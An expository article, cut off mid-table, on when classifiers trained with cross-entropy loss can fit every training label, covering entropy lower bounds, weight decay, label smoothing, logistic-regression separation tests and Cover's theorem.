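# Fitting every training label under cross-entropy loss: when it is possible and what it implies for generalisation

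## What interpolation means under cross-entropy loss

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A training procedure builds the classifier from examples that each come with a class, called the label. A classifier *interpolates* its training data when it reproduces every label. The word comes from numerical analysis, where an interpolating curve passes through every data point. Large neural networks often interpolate their training data, even when some of the labels are wrong, and many of them still classify new inputs well. Practitioners train most of these networks by minimising cross-entropy loss. A perfect fit is hard to define under that loss, because the lowest possible loss need not be zero, and usually no finite setting of the network's weights attains it.

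### Logits, probabilities and labels

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes computes three real numbers, called logits, for each photograph and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An exponential is never zero, so softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

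The one-hot vector (1, 0, 0) represents the label "cat". The cross-entropy on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, measured in nats. For the photograph above, it is 0.41 nats if the label is cat, 1.41 if it is dog and 2.41 if it is fox. If the model gave all three classes equal probability, it would be ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats for any label. The training loss is the average cross-entropy over the training set. Training error is a cruder measure, the share of training examples on which the predicted class differs from the label. Test error is the same share on new examples from the same source.

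If the photograph does show a cat, the correct logit beats the runner-up by 2 − 1 = 1. The smallest such difference over the whole training set is the margin, and a positive margin means zero training error. (Some authors also speak of the margin of a *problem*, meaning how far the likeliest class leads the others in true probability. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, warns against mixing the two.)

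Suppose a careless annotator introduces label noise by replacing 30 per cent of the correct labels with a class drawn at random from the three. A third of the replacements happen to be right, so 80 per cent of the labels are correct. The best possible classifier names the true animal every time, but it still disagrees with 20 per cent of new labels from the same annotator. This 20 per cent is the Bayes error. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) gives the general rule. If there are k classes, the original Bayes error is R, and a fraction ε of the labels is randomised, the new Bayes error is ε(k − 1)/k + (1 − ε)R, and the best classifier stays the same. A classifier with 26 per cent test error on the annotator's data would have an excess risk of 6 percentage points.

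Noise can also be measured in nats, as Nikolaou does, by the entropy of the label given the input. For the annotator's photographs, where the true class has probability 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, this entropy is 0.64 nats, and no model can have a lower expected cross-entropy on new data.

### The lowest training loss, and the gap above it

The lowest achievable cross-entropy loss depends on the training set. For example, a set of eight labelled examples might contain only five distinct photographs. Photograph A appears four times, labelled cat three times and dog once, and the other four photographs appear once each. A classifier computes the same logits for every copy of photograph A, so it cannot fit all four of its labels.

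Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, works out the accounting for language models, where the same stretch of text recurs in the training data with different continuations. The idea is to group identical inputs. Let πⱼ be the share of training examples that have distinct input j, let pⱼ(k) be the frequency of class k among that input's labels, and let qⱼ(k) be the model's probability for that class. Then

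training cross-entropy = −Σⱼ πⱼ Σₖ pⱼ(k) ln qⱼ(k).

Substituting ln q = ln p − ln(p/q) splits the sum in two:

training cross-entropy = −Σⱼ πⱼ Σₖ pⱼ(k) ln pⱼ(k) + Σⱼ πⱼ Σₖ pⱼ(k) ln[pⱼ(k)/qⱼ(k)].

The first part is the empirical entropy of the labels given the inputs, which depends only on the data. The second part is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the label frequencies at every input. The first part is therefore a lower bound on the training loss, called the *entropy lower bound*, and the second part is the *gap* between the loss and this bound.

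In the small data set, photograph A has label frequencies (¾, ¼, 0), whose entropy is 0.562 nats. A makes up half the examples and the other photographs contribute nothing, so the entropy lower bound is 0.281. A model with a training loss of 0.300 therefore has a gap of 0.019. The other 0.281 comes from the disagreement among A's labels, and more training cannot remove it.

To close the gap, the model must give photograph A the probabilities (¾, ¼, 0). The ratio of cat to dog is correct when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by ln 3, about 1.10, but no finite logits give fox a probability of exactly zero. With logits of (ln 3, 0, −s), the KL divergence at A is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ/4), which is 0.0017 at s = 5 and about 0.00001 at s = 10, but positive for every finite s. The loss at a photograph with a single label also stays positive for finite logits. If the correct logit exceeds both others by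 t, the loss is ln(1 + 2e⁻ᵗ), which is 0.013 at t = 5 and 0.00009 at t = 10.

In most cases, therefore, a zero-gap solution is a path along which the weights grow without limit and the gap tends to zero. Thrampoulidis shows that if some class never occurs with some input, a linear model on fixed features has a positive gap at every finite setting of its weights. If every class occurs with every input, a finite solution can exist. For example, if photograph A's label frequencies had been (½, ¼, ¼), logits of (ln 2, 0, 0) would have matched them exactly.

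In the usual image-classification data set, each input appears once, with one label. The entropy lower bound is then zero, however noisy the labels are, as Nikolaou stresses. If the careless annotator labels each photograph only once, a flexible enough model can push its training loss towards 0, although no model can average below 0.64 nats on new photographs. A gap of zero therefore means only that the model fits the training labels, including the wrong ones.

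### Three things called interpolation

Researchers use "interpolation" to mean zero training error, a training loss at its lower bound, or an exact fit of numerical targets under squared loss. A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. The table shows three possible sets of outputs for one photograph labelled cat. Squared loss here is the squared distance from the raw outputs to the one-hot target (1, 0, 0).

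| Outputs for cat, dog, fox | Predicted class | Squared loss | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | cat | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| (1, 0, 0) | cat | 0 | 0.55 |
| (10, 0, 0) | cat | 81 | 0.00009 |

All three rows have zero training error. The middle row also has zero squared loss, but its cross-entropy is more than half a nat. In the last row, cross-entropy is close to zero and squared loss is very large.

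Papers also define interpolation differently. Nikolaou calls a learner interpolating if it returns the training label at every training point, meaning it has zero training error. In 2018 Belkin and colleagues called such classifiers "overfitted", purely as a technical term, and reserved "interpolated" for classifiers with squared loss at or near zero. Interpolation in their sense implies zero training error, but a classifier can have zero training error without interpolating, as the first row of the table shows.

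Interpolation has its simplest mathematical meaning under squared loss. With n training examples and M adjustable weights, it means solving n equations in M unknowns, one equation per target, and the solution can be finite. Belkin (2021) notes in the survey *Fit without fear* that cross-entropy fits this definition badly. For two classes coded as y = ±1 and a single output f, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)), which reaches zero only if yf is infinite. Hence "interpolation only occurs at infinity", and a procedure that keeps reducing the loss towards zero must eventually leave any bounded region of weights. Belkin takes this as one reason to train classifiers with squared loss instead. A less drastic response is to study the limit itself, using the notion of a zero-gap solution.

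Suppose first that identical inputs always have the same label. A misclassified example has a probability of at most ½ on its label, so its loss is at least ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If the average loss over n examples is below 0.69/n, the model makes no mistakes. Zero gap therefore implies zero training error. Zero training error leaves the loss almost unconstrained, but a model that achieves it can approach the lower bound if its logits can be scaled up. Multiplying all of them by a large enough constant brings the probability of every correct prediction close to 1, provided the prediction is not a tie.

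This link does not hold when labels conflict. On the eight-example data set, a model whose gap tends to zero predicts cat for every copy of photograph A and is wrong on one copy, so its training error is one in eight. No classifier does better, and an exact fit under squared loss is also impossible, but the training loss can still approach its lower bound. It is therefore safest to use "interpolating classifier" only for zero training error and "zero gap" for claims about the loss.

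### The definition in optimisation theory

People who study training algorithms use another definition. Garrigos and Gower (2024), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, write the training loss as an average of functions fᵢ, where fᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the model's parameters. Interpolation holds if a single parameter setting minimises every fᵢ. Each minimum is taken over the parameters, with the example held fixed (*Localize, Restart, Accelerate*, 2026). Whether this condition holds depends on both the data and the model. According to Gower, Garrigos and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of an Idealized Stochastic Polyak Method*, it usually requires an overparameterised model, one with enough parameters to fit the training set in many ways.

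A seemingly stricter variant in *Convergence Conditions for Stochastic Line Search Based Optimization of Over-parametrized Models* (2024) requires every minimiser of the average loss to also minimise each individual loss. This holds automatically when a common minimiser exists, as Cortild, Ketels and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At a common minimiser, the average loss equals the average of the individual minima. Any other minimiser of the average loss must reach the same value. No individual loss can be below its own minimum, so if any were above it, the average would be too high.

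The definition is useful because every example's gradient is zero at the same point. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using one example or a small batch at a time, then has no noise at the solution and can converge fast with a constant step size.

Garrigos and Gower measure the distance from this ideal by the *function noise*, which is the infimum of the average loss minus the average of the infima of the individual losses. It is zero exactly when interpolation holds. Their theorem assumes that the average loss has a minimiser, which cross-entropy with one-hot labels lacks. But the function noise depends only on infima, so it is still defined when the losses approach their infima without reaching them.

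On the eight-example data set, the gap can tend to zero while the function noise stays positive. Raising the cat logit drives the loss on a cat copy of photograph A towards zero, and raising the dog logit does the same for the dog copy. Each of the eight losses can approach zero on its own, but they cannot all do so together, because their average cannot go below 0.281 nats. The function noise is therefore at least 0.281 nats, and it is exactly 0.281 for a model flexible enough to match the label frequencies, even though that model's gap tends to zero. More generally, if a model can push the loss on each example towards zero separately, its function noise equals the entropy lower bound plus the smallest gap it can approach.

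The disagreement disappears if we group the four copies of photograph A into one example with half the total weight and the loss −¾ ln q(cat) − ¼ ln q(dog). Unequal weights are allowed because Cortild and colleagues define interpolation for any probability distribution over the examples. The lowest value of the new loss is 0.562, so the weighted average of the lowest values is now 0.281. This equals the lowest average loss, so the function noise is zero.

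Grouping doesn't change the training loss, but it can change how SGD behaves. When the model gives photograph A probabilities very close to (¾, ¼, 0), the gradient with respect to the logits is about (−¼, ¼, 0) on each cat copy and (¾, −¾, 0) on the dog copy, so the gradients from the three cat copies cancel the one from the dog copy. An algorithm that draws the copies one at a time keeps moving back and forth, whereas one that processes the whole group together comes to rest there. Failure to interpolate the ungrouped data can therefore be informative about the algorithm without being evidence of a poor fit.

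### Why statisticians expected a perfect fit to do harm

According to a standard reference that Belkin quotes, a model with zero training error is "overfit to the training data and will ...", and there were respectable reasons to think so. Classical theory bounds test error by training error plus a term that grows with the richness of the model class and shrinks with the number of examples. On the careless annotator's data, an interpolating classifier has zero training error and at least 20 per cent test error, so the extra term is at least 0.2 however many examples there are. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, observe that the vast majority of earlier analyses allowed interpolation only with little or no label noise. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces part of the intuition to the older fixed-design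 setting, where the test inputs are the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. In that setting, any interpolating regression model has an expected squared error of 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Half of this error comes from the noise the model reproduces and half from the noise in the new label. A similar calculation applies to the annotator's photographs. Two independent labels for the same photograph agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so a classifier that repeats its training labels is wrong 34 per cent of the time, compared with a Bayes error of 20 per cent. An interpolating classifier cannot avoid this extra error at the training inputs, but new photographs are almost never among them, and the calculation does not imply any extra error elsewhere.

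## Finding the lowest cross-entropy that the training labels allow

We can compute the entropy lower bound before training a model. Without it, a training loss is hard to interpret, because 0.23 nats can be a nearly perfect fit to one data set and a mediocre fit to another.

### Counting the labels

Training examples with identical inputs form a group, and each group has an entropy given by the frequencies of its labels. The bound is the average of these entropies, weighted by each group's share of the training set.

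Suppose the data set with photograph A had ten examples instead of eight, made up of the same four copies of A (three labelled cat and one labelled dog) and six other photographs, all different. A's labels still have an entropy of 0.562 nats, and the other photographs contribute nothing, so the bound falls from 0.281 to 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.225 nats. A training loss of 0.23 nats is then only about 0.005 above the bound. If all ten photographs had been different, the bound would have been zero, and the same loss would have been 0.23 nats above it.

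You can also compute this bound directly from the counts, which is easier for a large data set. If group j has nⱼ examples, of which nⱼₖ have label k, the bound is (Σ nⱼ ln nⱼ − Σ nⱼₖ ln nⱼₖ)/n. Here that is (4 ln 4 − 3 ln 3)/10 = 0.225, because terms with a count of one are zero.

Two examples are identical if the model receives the same input for both. Different photographs can become identical if they are shrunk to thumbnails first, and a model that receives only the last two words of each sentence gets the same input for all sentences that share those words. Two photographs that still differ in a single pixel when the model receives them belong in separate groups, since a flexible enough model can give each its own label.

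### Why the minimum lies at infinity, and how scaling approaches it

With one label per input, the bound is zero, and finite logits cannot reach it. If z_y is the correct logit and z_k are the others, the loss on one example is

ln(1 + Σₖ e^(−(z_y − z_k))), summing over the wrong classes,

and every term of the sum is positive. Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, have a useful pair of terms here. They speak of interpolation when the training loss has reached its infimum and more parameters cannot lower it, and of *finite-norm* interpolation when parameters within fixed limits are enough. Softmax regression on one-hot labels allows the first but not the second.

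A model that already makes no training mistakes can approach the infimum by scaling alone. Suppose there are K classes and the margin is g > 0, so that on every training example the correct logit exceeds each of the others by at least g. Multiply all the logits by a constant c. Each difference is now at least cg, each of the K − 1 exponentials is at most e^(−cg), and therefore

loss ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−cg)).

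This holds for every example, and so for the average. The right-hand side tends to zero as c grows, so zero training error without ties is enough for a zero-gap solution. In most networks, the scaling only requires multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by c, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

With ten classes and a margin of 1, the loss is at most 0.00041 nats at c = 10 and 0.00000002 at c = 20. A smaller margin requires a larger c to reach the same bound. If g is 0.1, the bound is 1.46 nats at c = 10 and 0.80 at c = 20, and it doesn't fall to 0.00041 until c = 100. The number of classes matters much less. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.001 nats requires cg ≈ 9.1 with ten classes and only about 17.7 with 50,000, roughly the vocabulary size of a language model.

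### The four assumptions

The argument assumes that identical inputs never have conflicting labels, that the model has enough capacity to label every example correctly, that its logits can grow without limit, and that the training objective does not penalise large weights. Kudo (2025) makes the first two assumptions in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* and considers both reasonable in practice, because benchmark data sets generally contain no such conflicts and deep networks are flexible.

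If labels conflict, scaling up the best logits raises the loss. For the photograph with three cat labels and one dog label, the best cat logit is ln 3 above the dog logit. Multiplying both by 10 raises the probability of cat to 0.99998, but the average loss on the four copies rises from 0.562 to 2.75 nats because the one dog label now has a loss of 11. As with fox in the earlier example, only the logits of labels that never occur should keep falling. Suppose each observed label has a logit equal to the logarithm of its frequency, and each of the u unobserved labels has a logit of −s. The gap at that input is then ln(1 + u·e^(−s)), which tends to zero as s grows. With a single observed label, u is K − 1 and this is the earlier formula. Thrampoulidis finds the same division in linear models, where one part of the weights converges to finite values that give the observed labels their correct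 ratios and another part grows without bound.

A real network can do this on a small data set. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on an extract from the TinyStories collection of simple stories. The extract had a vocabulary of 104 words and about 3,050 contexts. Only about 400 of the contexts were distinct, so each occurred between seven and eight times on average. The training loss came within about 0.0001 nats of the entropy lower bound.

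If a model lacks the capacity to match the label frequencies, the lowest loss it can reach is above the entropy lower bound, and the difference can't be calculated from label counts alone. A language model's output layer, for example, can impose this limit. It computes a logit for each of V tokens (words or pieces of words) from D numbers that represent the context, and D is usually far smaller than V. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) restates the known result that, if every token occurs after every context, the model can match all the frequencies only if the table of their logarithms, with a row per context and a column per token, has rank at most D + 1.

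But Godey and Artzi also prove that D = 2 is enough to bring the probability of each context's most frequent next token as close as desired to its correct value. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) extend the analysis to contexts with k equally likely continuations. If the rest of the network can supply ideal representations, the layer needs D to be at least 2k, which is 2 for contexts with one continuation and 200 for contexts with a hundred.

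There is also some evidence that the output layer is not what limits how closely real models fit their training labels. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, fitted the next-token frequencies of about 84,000 contexts using only an output layer of width 2,560 and freely chosen representations. This fitted the frequencies far more closely than any full language model in the comparison did, including larger ones. The test was easier than real training, in which the models made some 300 billion predictions, so the same width may not be enough for the whole corpus.

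Even when a model can reach the bound, training may fail to get it there. Godey and Artzi built an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. The first symbol determines the rest, and a transformer with suitable weights can make the loss on the later symbols as small as desired. With D = 576, training became increasingly sensitive to the step size as the vocabulary grew towards 131,072 symbols, and eventually it did not converge properly at any step size they tried.

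The third assumption fails when the model's design caps its logits. If the correct logit can lead the others by at most B, the loss on a singly labelled input cannot go below ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−B)). Some classifiers use cosine similarities as logits, which lie between −1 and 1, so B = 2. With ten classes and no rescaling, such a classifier has a loss of at least 0.80 nats even if it gets every training example right. A cap on the size of the weights has a similar effect. For linear models that can approach the entropy lower bound, Thrampoulidis shows that the best weights under such a cap are as large as it permits, and that the gap between their loss and the bound shrinks exponentially as the cap is raised.

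### Weight decay

Weight decay breaks the fourth assumption by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Practitioners use it more often than an outright cap on the weights, which is rare.

The smallest example has two classes and a single weight w, which is also the lead of the correct logit. Training minimises

ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.01·w²/2.

Without the penalty, w would increase forever. With it, the derivative of the objective is zero where 1/(1 + e^w) = 0.01w, which gives w ≈ 3.36. The left-hand side is the probability the model gives to the wrong class, which is therefore about 0.034. The cross-entropy is also about 0.034 nats, and the penalty adds 0.056 to the objective.

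The entropy lower bound is still zero here, because weight decay does not alter the labels. The model classifies its example correctly, but training ends with its loss 0.034 above the bound. Dividing the penalty by 10 reduces this gap to 0.0053, and dividing it by 100 reduces the gap to 0.0007. Zhao and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for next-token prediction in an idealised model that can choose any representation for each context, provided the representations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. As the penalty approaches zero, the loss approaches the entropy lower bound and the logits grow without limit. We should therefore expect a small positive gap in a model trained with weight decay, and it does not indicate that the network is too small.

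### Label smoothing and other soft targets

Label smoothing changes the targets. In the version Kudo analyses, it multiplies the one-hot vector by 1 − α and spreads the remaining α evenly over all K classes, including the correct one. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The entropy of this target is 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.500 nats, so the smoothed training loss cannot go below 0.500 even if no two labels conflict.

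Finite logits reach this minimum because no target probability is zero. The correct logit must exceed each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91 ≈ 4.51. Adding the same number to all ten logits does not change the loss, so the minimisers form a line, as *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) notes.

Scaling the logits beyond that point increases the loss. *MaxSup* (2025) rewrites the smoothed loss as the ordinary cross-entropy plus α times the difference between the correct logit and the average logit. If the correct logit exceeds every other logit by t, the smoothed loss is ln(1 + 9e^(−t)) + 0.09t. As t grows, the first term approaches zero while the second increases linearly, so the loss is 0.90 nats at t = 10 and 1.80 at t = 20. At the best value, t = 4.51, the ordinary cross-entropy against the original labels is −ln 0.91 = 0.094 nats. The ordinary cross-entropy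 is the better measure for comparing runs with and without smoothing, because their training losses have different lower bounds.

Smoothing also means that zero training error no longer guarantees that a model can reach the lowest possible loss. An example is classified correctly when its correct logit is larger than the others, and scaling up the logits preserves this. But reaching the smoothed bound in the ten-class example requires the correct logit to exceed each of the other nine by exactly ln 91 on every training example. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) study the two-class linear case and point out that such a model generally cannot put every example on the target. Training instead clusters the logits as tightly as possible around the target, and the loss stays above the bound. They contrast this with a penalty on the weights, which constrains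 all the examples through one shared quantity and doesn't set a target for each example.

Many training runs use weight decay and smoothing together. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) derives the combined effect in an idealised model with balanced classes. With N training examples and a penalty of strength λ, the correct logit leads the others at the optimum by

ln(K/(α + λ√(KN)) − K + 1).

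When λ is zero, the lead is again ln 91 for the example above, and as both α and λ go to zero, the lead goes to infinity. If α + λ√(KN) reaches 1, the lead drops to zero and the model no longer distinguishes the classes, so a strong enough penalty can prevent zero training error.

To calculate the bound for soft targets of any kind, we average the target vectors within each group and then take the entropy of the average. For the photograph with three cat labels and one dog label, smoothing with α = 0.1 over three classes turns (0.75, 0.25, 0) into (0.708, 0.258, 0.033), and the entropy rises from 0.562 to 0.707 nats. In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities of a teacher model, which amounts to smoothing each example by a different amount. The lower bound is then the average entropy of the teacher's probabilities. These probabilities come from a softmax, so they are all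 positive, and a student that could match the teacher's logits would reach the bound with finite weights.

Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each example, leaves the bound at zero as long as the copies keep their labels and no two examples with different labels produce the same copy. If a cat photograph and a dog photograph are both cropped to the same patch of grass, the crops have conflicting labels even though the original photographs did not. Some schemes blend two photographs and their labels. A blend of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog has a target entropy of 0.61 nats, and the bound rises to the average target entropy over all the blends.

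### How often contexts repeat in text

For a language model, the input is the text so far and the label is the next token. How far the entropy lower bound is above zero depends on how often the same context recurs with different continuations. Thrampoulidis argues that this happens naturally in a large corpus. He gives the example of "She is excellent at her role as a", which might precede "doctor", "lawyer" or "reviewer", and calls a corpus in which every context has only one continuation "essentially improbable". But Godey and Artzi counted contexts in batches of up to a few million tokens from web documents and found that nearly all were unique.

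The length of the context accounts for most of the disagreement. Zucchet and colleagues note that beyond the first few tokens, every context in natural text appears at most a handful of times. To get contexts with many continuations and known frequencies, they built a data set from TinyStories in which each word depends only on the previous two. Modern language models use far more than two words of context. Counts within a batch also somewhat overstate how many contexts are unique, because a context that occurs once in a batch may recur elsewhere in the corpus.

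Izzo estimates the lowest possible cross-entropy for a whole corpus in the case of Pythia, a family of openly available language models with up to 12 billion parameters, which read text in windows of 2,048 tokens. A string of 20 or more tokens seldom recurs, and when it does, it is usually part of a longer duplicated passage, so the next token is the same too. Only the first 20 or so positions in each window can then have several continuations, which is at most 20/2,048, or about 1 per cent of all predictions. Even if all 100,000 tokens of a vocabulary were equally frequent at those positions, each position would contribute only ln 100,000 = 11.5 nats. This gives an upper bound of about 0.11 nats per token, and the true value must be much lower.

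As Thrampoulidis points out, the bound for text is not exactly zero, because thousands of windows begin with the same word and continue differently. But for models with long contexts it is close to zero, and nearly all of the training loss is the gap between the loss and the bound.

The Pythia models' cross-entropy is still far above the lowest value that the labels allow. Izzo compared their predictions with the next-token frequencies in the corpus, using a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated contexts. About a fifth of the predictions matched the frequencies almost perfectly, mostly in templates and computer code. Among the worst-fitted tenth, the typical context had occurred only twice. One context, ending "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", occurred once, so its label entropy is zero. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its prediction over many tokens, with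 an entropy of 6.15 nats, and gave almost no probability to the token that followed.

Contexts are also harder to fit when the next token is more uncertain. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the size of the same model's mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the entropy of the next-token frequencies. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on their two-word contexts, where they knew the true probabilities, and found that among equally frequent contexts, those with more possible continuations had a larger KL divergence. The few contexts that raise the bound above zero are therefore also among the harder ones to fit.

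## Testing whether a linear classifier can reach that minimum

The label counts determine the entropy lower bound, but whether the loss can reach it also depends on the model. For a linear classifier, we can check this before training. A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input's features, which are a fixed list of numbers, and training changes only the weights. The features may be raw measurements or the outputs of the last hidden layer of a frozen neural network. If the classifier also adds a constant to each logit, we can treat that constant as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1.

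### Separation and overlap

Suppose first that every input has one label and there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier then needs only one score, f(x), and predicts +1 when it is positive. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))), and fitting the weights by minimising this loss is called logistic regression. The product yf(x) is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

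*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2020) starts from Albert and Anderson's 1984 division of data sets into three cases. The lowest loss behaves differently in each.

| Case | Definition | Lowest average loss | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | Some weights make yf(x) > 0 on every example | 0 | Infinite |
| Quasi-complete separation | No weights do that, but some make yf(x) ≥ 0 on every example and > 0 on at least one | Positive | Infinite |
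| Overlap | Any weights that produce a nonzero score make yf(x) < 0 on at least one example | Positive | Finite |

For two classes, "separable data" means complete separation. Scaling up the separating weights takes the loss towards zero, as it does for any model that makes no training mistakes. When the classes overlap, scaling up the weights eventually increases the loss, because the loss on a misclassified example grows in proportion to the scale. The minimum is therefore at finite weights.

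Eight photographs of cats and dogs illustrate quasi-complete separation. The features are a constant, the animal's weight in kilograms, and whether it is on a lead. The four animals on leads are all dogs. The other four weigh 3, 4, 5 and 6 kg and are a cat, a dog, a dog and a cat. No cut-off on body weight separates these four, and by symmetry the classifier does best on them by giving both classes probability ½, at a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats each. Raising the coefficient of the lead feature drives the loss on the photographs of dogs on leads towards zero. The average loss over all eight therefore tends to 0.347 nats, half of ln 2, and never goes below it.

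So weights that grow without limit do not show that the gap is closing. *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, a documentation page for the SAS statistics package, makes the same distinction: as fitting continues, the log-likelihood (the negative of the total loss) tends to zero under complete separation and to a nonzero constant under quasi-complete separation. Statisticians usually treat both as a nuisance because they want finite, interpretable coefficients, but complete separation is desirable when the goal is to fit every label.

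### A linear programme that decides the case

A linear programme maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it reliably. Candès and Sur use this one to detect separation:

maximise Σᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ), subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every example, with every weight between −1 and 1.

Setting all the weights to zero satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is at least zero. It is positive if the data are separated, completely or quasi-completely, and zero if they overlap. The limits on the weights only keep the objective from growing without bound.

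A small change distinguishes all three cases. Give each example a variable tᵢ, and

maximise Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ tᵢ and 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1 for every example, with no limits on the weights.

The maximum is the number of examples that the classifier can get strictly right without getting any wrong. This is because if one set of weights gets one example strictly right and another set gets a different example strictly right, with no mistakes in either case, then their sum gets both strictly right, and scaling it up raises both tᵢ to 1. With n examples, a maximum of n means complete separation, zero means overlap, and anything in between means quasi-complete separation. For the cats and dogs, the maximum is 4 out of 8.

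With K classes, each example gives K − 1 comparisons between the correct logit and the others, and each comparison takes the place of one yf(x). *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves that a finite minimum exists exactly when these comparisons overlap. The theorem covers softmax regression and many other models for categorical data. It also allows several labels for the same input, since only the labels that occur add comparisons.

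Running the training and looking at the weights is less reliable. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, fit a logistic regression to a survey about trips to a lake in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it. The best coefficient for the fee is infinite, but the software stopped after 15 iterations and reported 15.98, with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst could easily conclude that the fee doesn't matter and remove it from the model, even though it perfectly predicts the outcome for everyone who paid.

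*Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression* (Kosmidis and Schumacher, 2020) shows the same failure on endometrial cancer data, where the software reported 18.19 for an infinite coefficient. When Kosmidis and Schumacher repeated the fit, allowing more iterations each time, that coefficient's standard error grew more than 20-million-fold before the algorithm stopped, while the other three standard errors settled at less than twice their first values. According to *Linear programming algorithms for detecting separated data in binary logistic regression models* (Konis, 2007), quasi-complete separation is harder to notice than complete separation, because the fitting procedure tends to meet its stopping rule before anything looks wrong. Complete separation usually makes the procedure break down visibly.

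In Konis's simulations, the linear programme took about as long as fitting the model. Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019) warn in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* that it needs a lot of computation when there are very many features. Rounding is also a difficulty because quasi-complete separation depends on some scores being exactly zero, so Rusch and colleagues let their software calculate with exact fractions. Rounding matters mostly for yes-or-no features such as the lead or the annual fee. Candès and Sur note that quasi-complete separation has probability zero if the features follow a continuous distribution such as the Gaussian.

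### XOR, and what one more feature can do

The exclusive-or (XOR) problem is a standard example of overlap. Its four inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The label y is +1 if the two coordinates differ and −1 if they agree, so y = −x₁x₂.

A linear classifier on the raw features computes f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the sum of yf(x) over the four examples, b, w₁ and w₂ each appear twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so the sum is always zero. The loss on each example is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s = yf(x). Because this function is convex, the average loss is at least its value at the average s, which is ln(1 + e⁰) = ln 2. Setting b, w₁ and w₂ to zero attains this. The entropy lower bound is zero, since each input has one label, so the smallest possible gap is 0.693 nats. The linear programme gives the same result, because four numbers that are all at least zero and add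 up to zero must all be zero.

When the data overlap, the weights with the lowest loss need not make the fewest mistakes. Here, the linear classifier with the lowest loss gives both classes probability ½ everywhere, for an average loss of 0.693 nats. The classifier f(x) = 1 − x₁ − x₂ gets three of the four labels right, but its average loss is 0.997 nats because it gives the wrong class probability 0.95 at (−1, −1).

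Adding the product x₁x₂ as another feature with weight −c gives yf(x) = c on all four examples. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−c)), which is 0.0067 nats at c = 5 and 0.00005 at c = 10. The gap approaches 0 as c grows, although the inputs and labels have not changed.

### How many labellings are separable

XOR is one of 16 ways to label its four inputs, and with the raw features and a constant, a linear classifier can fit 14 of them. The other failure is XOR with the labels reversed. The general count is known as Cover's theorem, after the information theorist Thomas Cover, who published it in a journal in 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already given it in a technical report, which credits several earlier authors. For n inputs with d features each, counting the constant if there is one, the number of separable labellings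 is

C(n, d) = 2 Σₖ (n − 1 choose k), summing over k from 0 to d − 1.

The inputs must be in general position, meaning that any d of them (or all, if there are fewer than d) are linearly independent, so none of these is a weighted sum of the others.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) sets out the proof, which adds one input at a time. Given a separable labelling of the first n inputs, if some separating boundary passes through the new input, a slight shift can put that input on either side, so both of its labels work. Otherwise only one does. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, d − 1) labellings allow both. Hence C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

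Ten inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings.

| Features | Separable labellings | Share |
|---|---|---|
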